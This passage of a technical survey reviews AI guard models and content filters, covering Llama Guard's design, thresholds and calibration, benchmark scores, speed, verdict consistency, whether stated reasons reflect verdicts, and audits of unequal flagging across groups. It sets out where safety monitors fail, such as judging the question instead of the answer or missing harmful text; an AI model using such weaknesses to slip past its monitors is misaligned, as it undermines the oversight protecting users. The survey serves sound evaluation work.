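Na trained LeanGuard on 127,465 labelled conversations. Training on a quarter of them gave an F1 score of 81.4 out of 100, compared with 82.9 for the full set, so retraining it for a new policy might take fewer conversations. When Na corrupted 30% of the training labels at random, F1 fell by only about 2.5 points. Annotators who all misread a rule in the same way would probably do more damage, because the classifier would learn their misreading.

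### A guard model with a list of harms

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) introduced a design that many later guards follow. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on about 10,500 labelled examples. The prompt contains a description of each harm category, the conversation, and an instruction to check either the user's messages or the assistant's. The model must answer "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", it must also list the numbers of the violated categories.

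In the Llama Guard paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The user's message is safe, but the assistant's reply is unsafe under "criminal planning". Llama Guard's original list had six categories. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama Guard 3 has 13, including defamation, privacy and elections.

The operator can get a score as well as a verdict by looking at how the model chose its first word. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a raw score, called a logit. If z_u is the logit for "unsafe" and z_s the logit for "safe", the softmax formula turns them into a probability:

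p(unsafe) = e^(z_u) / (e^(z_u) + e^(z_s)).

The probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, not on any other word the model might have written. If the logits are equal, the probability is 0.5, and if the "unsafe" logit is higher by 2, it is about 0.88.

Finer labels are harder to score from the first token alone. *SIRF* (2026) describes a content filter in which some labels begin with the same token. The system therefore records the probabilities of the first eight tokens and takes its score from the first position that determines the label.

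The operator can change the categories without retraining the model because they are in the prompt. Inan and colleagues prepared the model for this by removing categories from some training prompts. When they removed every category that a text violated, they changed its label to "safe", so the model learned to apply only the categories listed.

They then tested the guard on a dataset from OpenAI, which uses different categories. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect guard. The AUPRC rose from 0.837 to 0.847 when the prompt listed OpenAI's categories, and to 0.872 when it also included descriptions and a few examples.

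### A general model with a written policy

Databricks lets an operator write a policy in ordinary language and choose a model to apply it. The prompt also contains instructions for the judge's reply, which Databricks calls the output contract. The reply has up to three fields:

- "flagged", which is true if the text breaks the policy
- "confidence", an optional number from 0 to 1
- "reason", a short explanation when the text is flagged

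By default, Databricks blocks a text when "flagged" is true. The operator of a custom judge therefore makes it stricter or looser by rewording the policy rather than adjusting a threshold. The model generates its confidence figure as text, so the figure is not a probability calculated from logits. *SIRF* avoids such figures because earlier research found them generally too high.

The judge may also lack context. It can receive recent turns of the conversation, usually ten, when it checks a user's message to a model, but it receives only the answer when it checks the model's answer. If someone asks whether a named colleague has HIV and the assistant replies "Yes, since 2019", the judge receives only that reply, which looks harmless without the question.

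Each check is a separate model call, and the operator pays for the policy text in the prompt every time. A long policy could become expensive if the assistant handles many requests.

### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a text is forbidden, C_FP the cost of a wrongful block and C_FN the cost of a miss. Blocking the text has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the block is wrong if the text was permitted. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is the cheaper choice, or equally cheap, when

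(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. If they are equally harmful, it is 0.5, and if a wrongful block is nine times as harmful, it is 0.9. The operator needs only the ratio of the harms, which can differ between policies. For example, a policy against leaking medical records warrants a lower threshold than one against mild swearing.

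Raising a classifier's blocking threshold makes it block fewer answers. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tested a classifier with a "mild" mode, which replaced answers scoring 0.5 or more with a refusal, and a "strict" mode, which did so at 0.8 or more. Any answer that reaches 0.8 also reaches 0.5, so despite its name, the "strict" mode cannot block more than the "mild" one on the same answers.

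The experiment was too small to show this clearly. It used 50 prompts per test, and the model wrote new answers for each setting. Without extra safety instructions, the classifier rated 22% of the final responses to harmless prompts as harmful in mild mode and 32% in strict mode, as the thresholds would suggest. For requests to write malware, the rate was higher in mild mode (44%) than in strict mode (38%).

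### When a score is a probability

The cost formula assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 10% of the texts scoring 0.1 and about 80% of those scoring 0.8 are forbidden. Suppose that only 2% of the texts scoring 0.1 are forbidden, and that a miss costs 9 and a wrongful block costs 1. Following the formula would mean blocking 1,000 such texts at a total cost of 980, when passing them all would cost 180.

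Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group verdicts by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A guard that reports 95% confidence in every verdict but is right 85% of the time has an error of 10 percentage points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found average calibration errors of 11–29% in nine guard models, which tended to be overconfident. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested 13 guards, including two of those nine, on a partly overlapping set of tests and found average calibration errors from about 9% to 26%. Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest error. Llama Guard 3 had an error of 9.5%, and Qwen3Guard 8B, one of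 the most accurate guards, had an error of 13.8%.

A guard model can rank texts well and still classify them poorly at a fixed threshold. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B had a higher AUPRC than LLaDA-Guard (0.90 against 0.85), but at a threshold of 0.5 its F1 was lower (69 against 78).

One remedy is temperature scaling. The operator divides the logits by a number, chosen on labelled examples, before applying softmax. If the gap between the logits is 4, the score is 0.98, and dividing the logits by 2 lowers it to 0.88. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) used this method to cut the calibration error of another small guard, ResponseGuard, from 4.3% to 1.5%.

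Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't improve a guard's poor ranking of texts. *SIRF* concludes that its filter needs a good ranking more than accurate probabilities. Its developers choose each threshold directly from the scores, aiming for high precision, and reset it for every new model. This avoids the calibration problem, but the threshold still depends on the data used to choose it.

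Calibration, like precision, depends on how common forbidden texts are. Suppose a guard is well calibrated on a test set where half the texts are forbidden, but only 1% of live answers are. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 on the test set. For live answers the odds shrink by a factor of 99, to 1 to 11, so the real probability is about 8%. An operator whose costs call for a threshold of 0.1 should then block at a raw score of about 0.92. (This assumes that the forbidden and permitted texts otherwise resemble those in the test set.)

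### Accuracy in late 2026

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) compared their guard with others, mostly using published scores. One column of the table gives the average F1 for harmful answers over six English test sets, and the other gives the F1 on a 17-language test.

| Guard | Parameters | English | 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | 83.6 | 83.1 (separate version) |
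| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 billion | 83.6 | 78.1 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 81.4 | 63.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 billion | 80.9 | 80.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 70.5 | 65.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 68.9 | 53.4 |

Shieldstral and GPT-OSS-Safeguard accept a policy written by the operator, and the table suggests that a model can offer this flexibility without losing much accuracy. Their multilingual scores come from a slightly different test, so those scores are only a rough guide.

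HaloGuard's result is impressive for a model of its size, but it probably overstates how well the guard would do on other data. Its developers studied its errors on these six test sets and wrote training examples to correct them, although they kept the test texts out of the training data. They also chose its thresholds on the same sets, which seems to matter less. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each set and tested on the other, F1 was 83.3.

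A guard's scores can vary widely between test sets, which its average doesn't show. HaloGuard scored 96.4 on one set and 71.9 on another, where it missed 30% of the harmful answers. GPT-OSS-Safeguard's scores ranged from 63.8 to 93.8. The selection of test texts can affect the score more than the choice of guard. On the SafeRLHF set, WildGuard scored 64 in this comparison but 92 in the one by Lek and colleagues, who used a filtered sample of 1,000 answers.

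Some of the recorded errors may also not be mistakes by the guard. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an earlier version of HaloGuard and attributed 67% to the guard, 19% to wrong labels in the test sets and 18% to differences in policy, with some errors counted twice. They judged them by their own policy, so another team might divide them differently. An operator would learn more from labelling a few hundred of its own answers under its own policy than from small differences in this table.

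### Judging the question instead of the answer

A guard that sees both the question and the answer can learn to ignore the answer. In HaloGuard's first training set, 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by reacting to dangerous-sounding questions. When tested on pairs of one safe and one harmful answer to the same question, it judged both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs.

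They then trained a copy on 106,043 new answers, pairing safe and harmful answers to the same question. About half of the harmful ones started harmlessly. Averaging the parameters of the old and new models raised F1 on the English tests from 72.8 to 83.6 and removed 38% of the false positives.

Lek and colleagues looked for the same weakness in other guards. They paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe question and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe question, the share of answers flagged as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3, but only 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The rise was almost zero for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate prompts for checking questions and answers.

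Abdulkadir's classifier may have had this problem too. In the mild mode it replaced every answer that scored 0.5 or more with a refusal, yet it still rated 90% of the final responses to jailbreak prompts as harmful. This would make sense if it was reacting to the prompts, which were still part of the text it scored.

Because of this weakness, an output guardrail can block a good refusal to a harmful question. Removing the question from the guard's input would prevent this, but the guard would then lack the context to classify answers like "Yes, since 2019".

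### Unfamiliar text and other languages

Llama Guard's first tests showed how much a guard's performance depends on whether the data resembles its training data. Its AUPRC was 0.945 on prompts from its own dataset and 0.626 on ToxicChat. It still did better on ToxicChat than the two commercial tools in the comparison, and some of the gap between its two scores comes from different definitions of harm.

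Newer guards can still misclassify harmless text that contains alarming words. Lek and colleagues tested guards on harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito". Llama Guard 3 classified 95% of them correctly, WildGuard 77% and the smallest Granite Guardian model only 28%. These rates are for prompts and could differ for answers.

Scores can drop more in languages other than English. WildGuard lost 18 points in the multilingual test above, and Llama Guard 4 lost 15. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests guards in African languages, also found that they scored highest in English and calls English-only tests a "deceptive ceiling". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) suggests that guards can work across languages but have had too little training in separating safe from harmful text outside English.

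Results from multilingual training support that explanation. *IndicGuard* (2026) trained a guard on English and ten Indian languages, and its average F1 for answers in the Indian languages was only about one point below its F1 for English. The multilingual HaloGuard was trained on about a million conversations in 17 languages, but its training and test data came from the same project, so its score of 83.1 may not carry over to other multilingual text. A company with French-speaking users should test its guard on French answers even if the vendor lists French as supported.

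### Speed and written reasoning

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes time. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several guard designs, processing eight texts at a time. Qwen3Guard has a middle label for controversial text, which counts as unsafe under strict scoring and safe under loose scoring.

| Guard | F1, requests | F1, answers | Time per text |
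|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.8 | 65.1 | 29 ms |
| WildGuard | 77.8 | 77.9 | 74 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 76.5 | 81.3 | 64 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 83.7 | 79.1 | 64 ms |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.0 | 81.0 | 792 ms |
| REALGUARD 8B | 82.8 | 81.6 | 57 ms |

GuardReasoner generates about 269 tokens of reasoning per text. Instead of writing out its reasoning, REALGUARD feeds its internal state back in as the next input, usually once or twice, and then gives its verdict. The researchers trained it by replacing written reasoning with these wordless steps in stages, starting with the part about the request.

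At 8 billion parameters, this raised F1 for requests from 80.98 to 82.82 and cut the time from 792 to 57 milliseconds. REALGUARD started from a fully trained GuardReasoner, so the extra training may account for some of the gain in F1. The choice between strict and loose scoring made a bigger difference to Qwen3Guard's result for requests.

Written reasoning seems unlikely to improve these verdicts. Na trained two versions of a language model with about 1.2 billion parameters, one to write reasoning before its verdict and one to give only the verdict. F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. But Na used small models and standard tests of harmful content, and expects reasoning to help more with rules that take several steps to apply. A company policy with many exceptions may require such steps.

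Written reasoning can also make a guard's score less useful. In Na's study of ResponseGuard, 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons were almost exactly 0 or 1, which leaves hardly any room to adjust the threshold. In the LeanGuard study, when thresholds were set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts, LeanGuard caught 45% of harmful texts and GuardReasoner caught 10%.

Fast guards can check an answer while the model is still writing it. ResponseGuard takes 68 milliseconds per check and can run after every sentence. It stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but with a threshold of 0.5 it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Every extra check is another chance for a false positive, so a threshold that works for complete answers may be too low when the guard checks every sentence.

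HaloGuard checks every token and stops the answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The check takes 0.37 milliseconds per token on a powerful graphics processor handling 64 answers at once. Without such hardware, the small classifiers have a clear advantage. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guard models take on the order of seconds on an ordinary processor.

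### Getting the same verdict twice

If a guard model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and its verdict is sampled at random from its probabilities, it will block the same text about 60% of the time. Comparing 0.6 with a fixed threshold gives the same verdict every time, although small rounding differences between machines can change the verdict when a score is right at the threshold. The filter in *SIRF* always picks the most probable token and runs on a fixed setup, and its developers choose the thresholds on that setup.

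A model judge can give different verdicts on the same input, and writing a longer reply gives it more opportunities to vary. Databricks warns that its judges' verdicts are non-deterministic, and Ayyagari still found variation when testing model judges at a temperature of zero. When Na had a guard regenerate its reasoning for the same inputs at a moderate temperature, 2.5% of the verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images changed between two runs. An operator who needs to explain a past block should therefore keep the original verdict, since a rerun may give a different one.

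### What the stated reason is worth

A model judge's stated reason may sound convincing even if it didn't cause the verdict. Databricks specifies an output format that lists "flagged" before "reason". If the judge generates the fields in that order without reasoning first, the verdict is already fixed when the explanation begins.

Asking for the reasoning first does not solve this. Na had GuardReasoner write its reasoning several times for each input, and the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs, though each version may simply have made the same good argument. In a second test, which gives stronger evidence, Na trained a simple program to recognise the verdict from the guard's internal state at the end of its reasoning, then applied the program to earlier states. The program's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. The guard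 seems to have settled on its verdict before writing the argument for it.

REALGUARD uses a separate model to explain its verdicts, and only on request. Generating an explanation adds about 245 milliseconds for the largest version. A language model rated up to 88% of the explanations acceptable, but an acceptable explanation can still misstate what produced the verdict.

A more direct way to find the cause is to change the text and score it again. LLaDA-Guard can hide one token at a time and measure how much the score falls. Lek and colleagues tested this method by replacing the tokens it identified in unsafe prompts. Qwen3Guard then classified 61% of the prompts as safe, compared with at most 53% when they chose the tokens with a less direct method. With any guard that returns a score, an operator can run a similar test by hand by deleting a sentence from a blocked answer and checking whether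 the score drops below the threshold.

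## How filters treat toxic, biased and identity-related text

Toxic output insults, threatens or dehumanises someone. It counts as hate speech if it attacks people for belonging to a protected group, such as a religion or an ethnic group. Biased output states or implies a stereotype about a group, and it can be polite. For example, an assistant might courteously advise a manager to pass over an older applicant on the grounds that older people struggle with software.

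A filter can also make more errors on text about some groups than on text about others. It might block harmless answers about one religion more often than about another, or miss abuse aimed at women more often than abuse aimed at men. Both problems can occur even when the overall error rate is low.

### Why stereotypes are hard to filter

*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Reddit. One user mentions a stereotype to object to it, complaining about mistaken identity "because they think every black person is a criminal". Another repeats a stereotype without using an offensive word, writing that Arabs are rich. A word list that flagged "black" and "criminal" together would catch the complaint and miss the comment about Arabs.

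People also disagree about such texts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators with more racist views tended to overlook toxicity in insults to Black people and to see it in ordinary African American English. In a French hate speech test that Sabadin and colleagues used, individual annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless examples hateful. A classifier trained on labels like these learns the most common view among its annotators.

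Majumdar and colleagues tested several models on twelve English datasets of hate speech and stereotypes. This table gives F1 scores for deciding whether a text was biased. The two Llama models received a written policy and ten worked examples, while DeBERTa is a smaller classifier trained on the same datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 70B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hate and abuse | 90 | 92 | 91 |
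| ToxiGen | Hate and abuse, written by a model | 84 | 82 | 83 |
| StereoSet | Stereotypes | 36 | 76 | 77 |
| BBQ | Stereotypes | 17 | 74 | 95 |
| WinoBias, part 1 | Gender and occupations | 1 | 42 | 92 |

Llama Guard 3 was about as good as the others at detecting hate, but it missed most stereotypes even when given the policy. DeBERTa's scores probably overstate its ability. It scored 100 on another set of sentences about gender and occupations, which suggests that it had learned how the test sentences were built.

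Bias in the occupation sentences is also hard to filter because it appears only across many answers. A single answer in which the nurse is a woman is fine, so a guardrail that checks one answer at a time cannot detect that a model makes nearly every nurse a woman.

Most of these tests use text written by people. *HateBench* (2025) found that hate speech detectors could perform differently on text written by language models, even when the target was the same group. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), one model played a user who avoided stating stereotypes, and ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, afterwards checked each question and model answer. Some biased answers still got through. *BiasGuard* (2025) trains a model to reason from written fairness rules before it judges an answer, and reports better accuracy and fewer false alarms than existing bias classifiers on five datasets.

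### Earlier findings on dialects and blocklists

Researchers have known for years that toxicity classifiers make unequal errors across groups, and Sabadin and colleagues review the main studies. In 2018 Dixon and colleagues showed that a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity because abusive training examples often mention the group. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when they were told the tweet's likely dialect, so part of the bias came from the labels. In 2021 Dias Oliva and colleagues found that a widely used toxicity scorer rated many drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because it scored playful insults between friends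 as hostile.

Older classifiers with this problem are still available. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested one, toxic-bert, which on average scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic than standard American English.

Developers use blocklists to filter unwanted text out of a language model's pretraining data. One common blocklist, the Shutterstock list, removes text that contains any of its terms, most of which are sexual. A 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues found that blocklists of this kind also removed harmless text by and about gay and transgender people, sex educators and sex workers.

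### The June 2026 audit

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked whether current filters and guard models still treat groups unequally. They took English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and picked out sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. They then ran seven systems on them:

- Hatebase, a list of mainly racist and misogynist slurs
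- the Shutterstock list
- Dolma's toxicity classifier, which helped to clean the training data of an open language model
- HateBERT, a classifier whose base model was trained on posts from banned Reddit communities
- the guard models Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, each with roughly 8 billion parameters

The guard models disagreed a good deal. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard's agreement was much lower, at 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard.

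Part of the reason is that the guards enforce different policies. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, about two-thirds of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's verdicts concerned toxicity and how groups are represented. Qwen3Guard's largest categories were non-violent crime and politically sensitive topics. A company that switches guards therefore also changes its policy, unless it writes its own policy.

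Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, found similar disagreement among seven other systems, including commercial moderation services and general models. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group, while other systems gave more weight to the sentence's overall sentiment. Either policy could be reasonable, depending on who uses the assistant.

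In the audit, the Shutterstock list agreed with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard at a kappa of 0.50, and with Llama Guard at 0.25. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the guards' decisions are strongly associated with the words on blocklists. But a guard that classified every sentence correctly by its meaning would also agree with a list of sexual words if its policy prohibited sexual content and the sample contained a lot of pornography. Researchers would have to test the guards on harmless sentences containing the same words to tell whether the decisions depend on the words themselves or on the meaning of the sentences.

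The table shows the share of sentences each system flagged. The audit compared each region's share with that of all the other regions combined, which was 26% for Llama Guard.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Shutterstock | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Dolma | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
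| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

The Shutterstock list and all three guards flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The paper says that mentions of non-binary people were also flagged more often than mentions of men, but in its own figures two guards flagged them less often, Llama Guard by a small margin (18.9% against 19.4%) and MD-Judge by a larger one (23.8% against 31.3%).

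Two annotators then read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter flagged and 91.3% of those that a guard flagged.

### How far the audit's figures can be trusted

The rates in the table are far higher than an ordinary user would encounter, because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, the guards labeled only 1.5–4.2% "unsafe".

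This selection can also create a difference between groups. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and 40 in each set contain sexual words. Another 10 sentences in the first set and 40 in the second contain slurs. A guard that flags only the sexual sentences flags 4% of each set. But among the sentences that a filter for slurs and sexual words has already flagged, the guard flags 40 out of 50 in the first set (80%) and 40 out of 80 in the second (50%). These numbers are invented, but the audit's transgender sentences did contain fewer listed slurs and more listed sexual words than its cisgender ones.

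The published figures also don't quite match the description of the sample. If every sentence had at least one filter flag, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100% for each group. For cisgender people they add up to 77%, so at least 23% of those sentences had no flag.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026), an earlier benchmark that shares an author with the audit, avoids the selection problem by measuring what share of all mentions of named people each filter would remove. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. The gap between women and men is therefore real for this filter, although it affects a small share of sentences. Part of the gap comes from what the sentences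 are about, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. The study did not test guard models or report on transgender people.

A higher flag rate is also not the same as a higher error rate. The audit compares how often systems flag each group, which researchers call demographic parity. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) defines it as a gap of zero in

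|P(flagged | group A) − P(flagged | group B)|.

This measure doesn't account for whether the flags were correct. If web pages that mention transgender people contain more pornography, a guard that correctly flagged all pornography would fail the test. Showing that guards make more mistakes about one group would have required correct labels for the sentences in each group.

The Central American result looks even less reliable. Three systems flagged nearly every sentence, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8%. One advert or pornographic page copied across many sites could produce this pattern. The paper reports only that there were at least 50 Central American sentences, and it does not mention removing duplicates. Its confidence intervals for these rates also treat every sentence as independent, so 50 copies of one advert would count as 50 pieces of evidence. The result is poor evidence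 of bias against Central Americans until someone removes the duplicates and recalculates the rates.

The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 500 that the annotators judged contain more borderline cases than a random sample would. The 91.3% figure is therefore not the share of a guard's blocks that are wrong. The paper also doesn't report what share of the unflagged sentences the annotators would have kept, which would show whether the flags were informative.

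Both annotators were linguistics students on an internship. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46 because they kept most sentences, and chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. Their reasons show how hard the judgements were. In one case, an annotator wanted to remove an advert for webcam performers because it objectified sex workers. In another, an annotator wanted to keep an advert for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might feel unrepresented without it.

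The annotators also had to decide whether to remove a web page from a model's training data, while an operator has to decide whether an assistant should say something to a customer. Someone could sensibly keep the Hyderabad advert in an archive and still not want a bank's assistant to write it. The audit gave the guards the sentences as if a user had typed them, so it didn't test the guards on model answers.

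Finally, the researchers counted Qwen3Guard's middle verdict, "controversial", as unsafe. When Sabadin and colleagues tested the smallest Qwen3Guard, it flagged 41% of harmless English examples if only "unsafe" counted, and at least 78% if "controversial" counted too.

The audit establishes that popular guards give conflicting results and flag many sentences that two careful readers would keep. It gives good reason to test a guard on harmless text about transgender people and women, but it does not show how many more mistakes the guard will make on such text.

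### Changing only the name of the group

A cleaner test keeps the sentence the same and changes only the group. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, did this with HateCheck, a set of English test sentences written for hate speech detectors. They filled each of 421 templates with seven groups in turn: women, transgender people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four general models from Chinese companies judged the resulting sentences in September 2026.

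For each template, Wang and Song take the model's error for one group (1 if it is wrong, 0 if it is right) and subtract its average error for the other six. If a model misses an insult to women but catches the same insult to the other six groups, the difference for women is 1. If it also misses the insult to three of those groups, the difference is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. A group's excess error is the average of these differences over all the templates.

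All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but two of them missed more hate against women, Hy4 Preview by 8.3 percentage points and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but treated the same sentence about transgender people as hate speech. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not reliably help, and it made Hy4 miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition left out.

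Differences in false positive rates partly reflected which examples the tests contained. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors were on slurs that speakers used affectionately about their own group, and the test contained such sentences for only some groups. On identical sentences, the excess fell to 3.6 points. *SITO* (2026) found a similar effect in a commercial filter. The filter's false positive rate looked higher for Ukrainian (4.3%) than for English (1.3%), but all the Ukrainian errors came from one kind of deliberately difficult example.

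These results are compatible with the audit. The same guard can flag too many harmless sentences about women because they contain sexual words, and also miss insults to women because it classifies them as personal quarrels. Raising or lowering its threshold would reduce one error and increase the other.

The templates leave out how the speaker talks. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Speaks Matters* that models can classify the same statement differently when it includes signs of the speaker's ethnicity or dialect, although larger models did so less.

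### Reporting both kinds of error

An operator that looks only at false positives can badly misjudge which groups a filter serves well. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it, and on hateful sentences without slurs or swearing. The Hindi examples were written in Latin letters. Two of the researchers work for a company that sells safety software.

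| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Hindi: harmless flagged | Hindi: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% | 61% | 0% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 58% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41% | 15% | 23% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26% | 9% | 20% | 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% | 57% | 40% |

The word list produced no false positives in Hindi because it contained Hindi words only in their native script and matched nothing. Judged on false positives alone, it would appear to serve Hindi speakers best. Error rates on ordinary answers should be lower than in these tests, because the test sentences are meant to be difficult and the guard models were built to check requests to an assistant rather than social media posts.

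Small samples can also make groups look unequal when they aren't. If a filter's true error rate is 10% for each of ten groups and an operator tests 100 texts per group, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by about 9 points on average by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that an operator needs about 200 texts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's error rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference.

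### What it costs to make errors more equal

Some inequality would remain even if a guard's scores were equally reliable for every group. Let p be the share of texts about a group that are forbidden, P the guard's precision and R its recall. The false positive rate is then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − P) / P] × R.

A guard with the same precision and recall for two groups can still wrongly flag harmless texts about them at different rates. Suppose its precision is 67% and its recall is 80% for both. If 5% of the texts about the first group are forbidden, the guard wrongly flags 2.1% of the harmless ones. If 10% of the texts about the second group are forbidden, perhaps because people abuse that group more often, it wrongly flags 4.4%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with calibrated scores and one threshold for everyone. The group with a 50% base rate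 had a false positive rate of 27%, and 28% of its cases were missed. The group with a 30% base rate had a false positive rate of 9%, and 53% of its cases were missed.

The operator could raise the threshold for texts about the group that receives more abuse until the false positive rates matched. But the guard would then miss more of that abuse.

Developers have tried to fix the training instead, with mixed results. One method, reweighting, makes some training examples count for more, for example those about rarely mentioned groups. Majumdar and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without it:

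| Classifier | Harmless flagged | Biased texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, ordinary training | 20% | 7.5% |
| DeBERTa, reweighted | 23% | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 large, ordinary training | 30% | 11.0% |
| GPT-2 large, reweighted | 55% | 2.9% |

Reweighting narrowed the differences between groups in missed bias, but it could slightly widen the differences in false positives. Replacing the reweighted GPT-2 classifier with the ordinary one would nearly halve the false positives but let through almost four times as many biased texts. DeBERTa has a much better trade-off, so choosing a better base model may help more than reweighting a poor one. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups with more true cases, although it may help if the original labels missed many of those cases.

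*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) compared six training methods for hate speech classifiers. With the language model BERT, one method, which changes how the model spreads its attention across words, narrowed the gap between religions from 5.8 to 5.0 points for false positives and from 30.9 to 26.5 points for missed hate. It lowered accuracy by one point. For race, the same method widened both gaps. Another method, which balances the training examples by group and label, narrowed the false positive gap between religions to 3.1 points but widened the gap in missed hate to 33.1.

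*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) tested two methods meant to stop a classifier from relying on dialect. Neither method did much to narrow the gap in false positives between African American English and white-aligned English. Both increased false positives for white-aligned English, so even a narrower gap would not have meant better treatment for speakers of African American English.

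A guard model that raises few false alarms can still miss many harmful texts. The four guard models Hu tested all raised fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Some of the missed texts involved harms that the guards were not designed to catch, so an operator whose policy covers those harms would need another check.

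## Choosing between rules and classifiers, and combining them

In November 2026, Amer and colleagues published a theorem that separates the policies a program can enforce without error from those that no program can. It is a good place to start when choosing a check.

### What a guardrail can enforce exactly

If a model can output any text, an exact guard, meaning one that never blocks allowed text or passes forbidden text, exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

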